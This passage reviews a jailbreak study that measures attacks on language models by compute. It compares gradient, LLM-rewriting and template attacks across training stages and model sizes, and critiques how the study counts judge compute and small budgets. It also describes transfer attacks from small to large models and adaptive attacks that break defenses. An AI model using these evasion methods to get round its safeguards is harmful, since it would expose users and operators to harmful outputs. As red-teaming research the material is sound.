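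$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2NL$$

and count a backward pass as two forward passes. They also include any second model that writes the attacks and the judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is harmful.

One study tested ten models with three attacks. One attack uses the model's gradients, one has another language model rewrite the request after each failure, and one applies ready-made templates. Each attack had up to ten steps and ten random seeds on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The study repeated the tests on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, and the model rankings on the two sets agreed closely. For each budget, it plotted the success rate against the average compute used so far and recorded the compute at which the rate first reached 50%.

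The benefit of counting compute is clearest on an 8-billion-parameter model with no safety training. All three attacks succeeded on every request within ten steps, so success rates alone would not distinguish them. Reaching 50% success took 59.3 trillion operations for the gradient attack, 11.2 trillion for the rewriting attack and 9.2 trillion for the templates.

Three further versions of this model come from successive stages of training. The first learned from example answers, the second from people's or models' preferences between answers, and the third from tasks with answers that a program can check. These are the success rates after ten steps:

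| Training stage | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Templates | Trillion operations to reach 50% (templates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 |
| Example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% | 52.4 |
| Preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% | 40.9 |
| Checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% | 25.7 |

The model was hardest to attack after the first stage, and later training made it easier again. Success rates show the same pattern, so the compute figures mostly confirm it. In a second comparison, the rewriting attack succeeded less often on a model with extra safety training than on the version without it (75% against 98%), but the gradient attack succeeded more often (67% against 36%). Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the safety training used ordinary sentences, while the gradient attack finds strings that look nothing like them. The compute that the template attacks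 needed on the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

Operation counts are hard to compare across models of different sizes. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the gradient attack needs 20 times as much compute to reach 50% success on a 7-billion-parameter model as on one with half a billion. But a pass through the larger model already takes about 15 times as many operations, so part of the increase would appear even if the larger model were no harder to fool. Success after ten steps is better evidence that the larger model is harder to fool, since it falls from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger. For the templates, success falls only from 99% to 94%.

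The judge also distorts the results. By the published formula, the 8-billion-parameter judge needs at least 29 trillion operations to read one answer, while the half-billion-parameter model needs about 0.25 trillion to write it. Nearly all the compute measured for a template attack on the small model would then go to judging, which a real attacker could avoid by reading the answer. But the published totals don't match the formula. The lowest is 8.2 trillion operations, less than the formula gives for judging a single answer. The absolute figures are therefore unreliable, and comparisons between attacks that use a lot of compute and attacks that use little depend on how much of the judge's compute they include.

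The budgets were also small. By the same formula, ten steps of the gradient attack on an 8-billion-parameter model take about 2,500 trillion operations. *Claudini*, which also counts floating-point operations, allowed 300,000 trillion for a single attack in its final test. When Ehghaghi and colleagues report that an attack never reached 50%, they mean within ten steps. Compute does limit what researchers test here, because the ten steps already took 3 to 10 GPU hours per model and seed, so 500 steps could take 150 to 500 hours.

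Other work on language models points to both explanations. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Howe and colleagues, which found that attacks improve predictably with more compute, while larger models are not consistently more robust. They also cite Nasr and colleagues, who in 2025 broke twelve recent defenses with adaptive attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. The defenses' own papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Cinà and colleagues compare attacks on image classifiers by giving each the same number of passes. Equal passes wouldn't make attacks on language models comparable, because a step can involve several models of different sizes and texts of different lengths.

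Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that defenders should aim to make attacks require too much compute for realistic attackers, since perfect robustness is out of reach. Their own transfer test shows a weakness in this idea. They ran the gradient attack on the half-billion-parameter model and tried the results on a different 8-billion-parameter model, where 15% of the requests succeeded. An attacker who does this computes gradients only on the small model and needs only a few queries to the large one. They tried no attacks designed for a particular defense, so a better attack could break the same model with less compute than they report. Their compute figures are therefore upper bounds, just as robust accuracy is for an image classifier.
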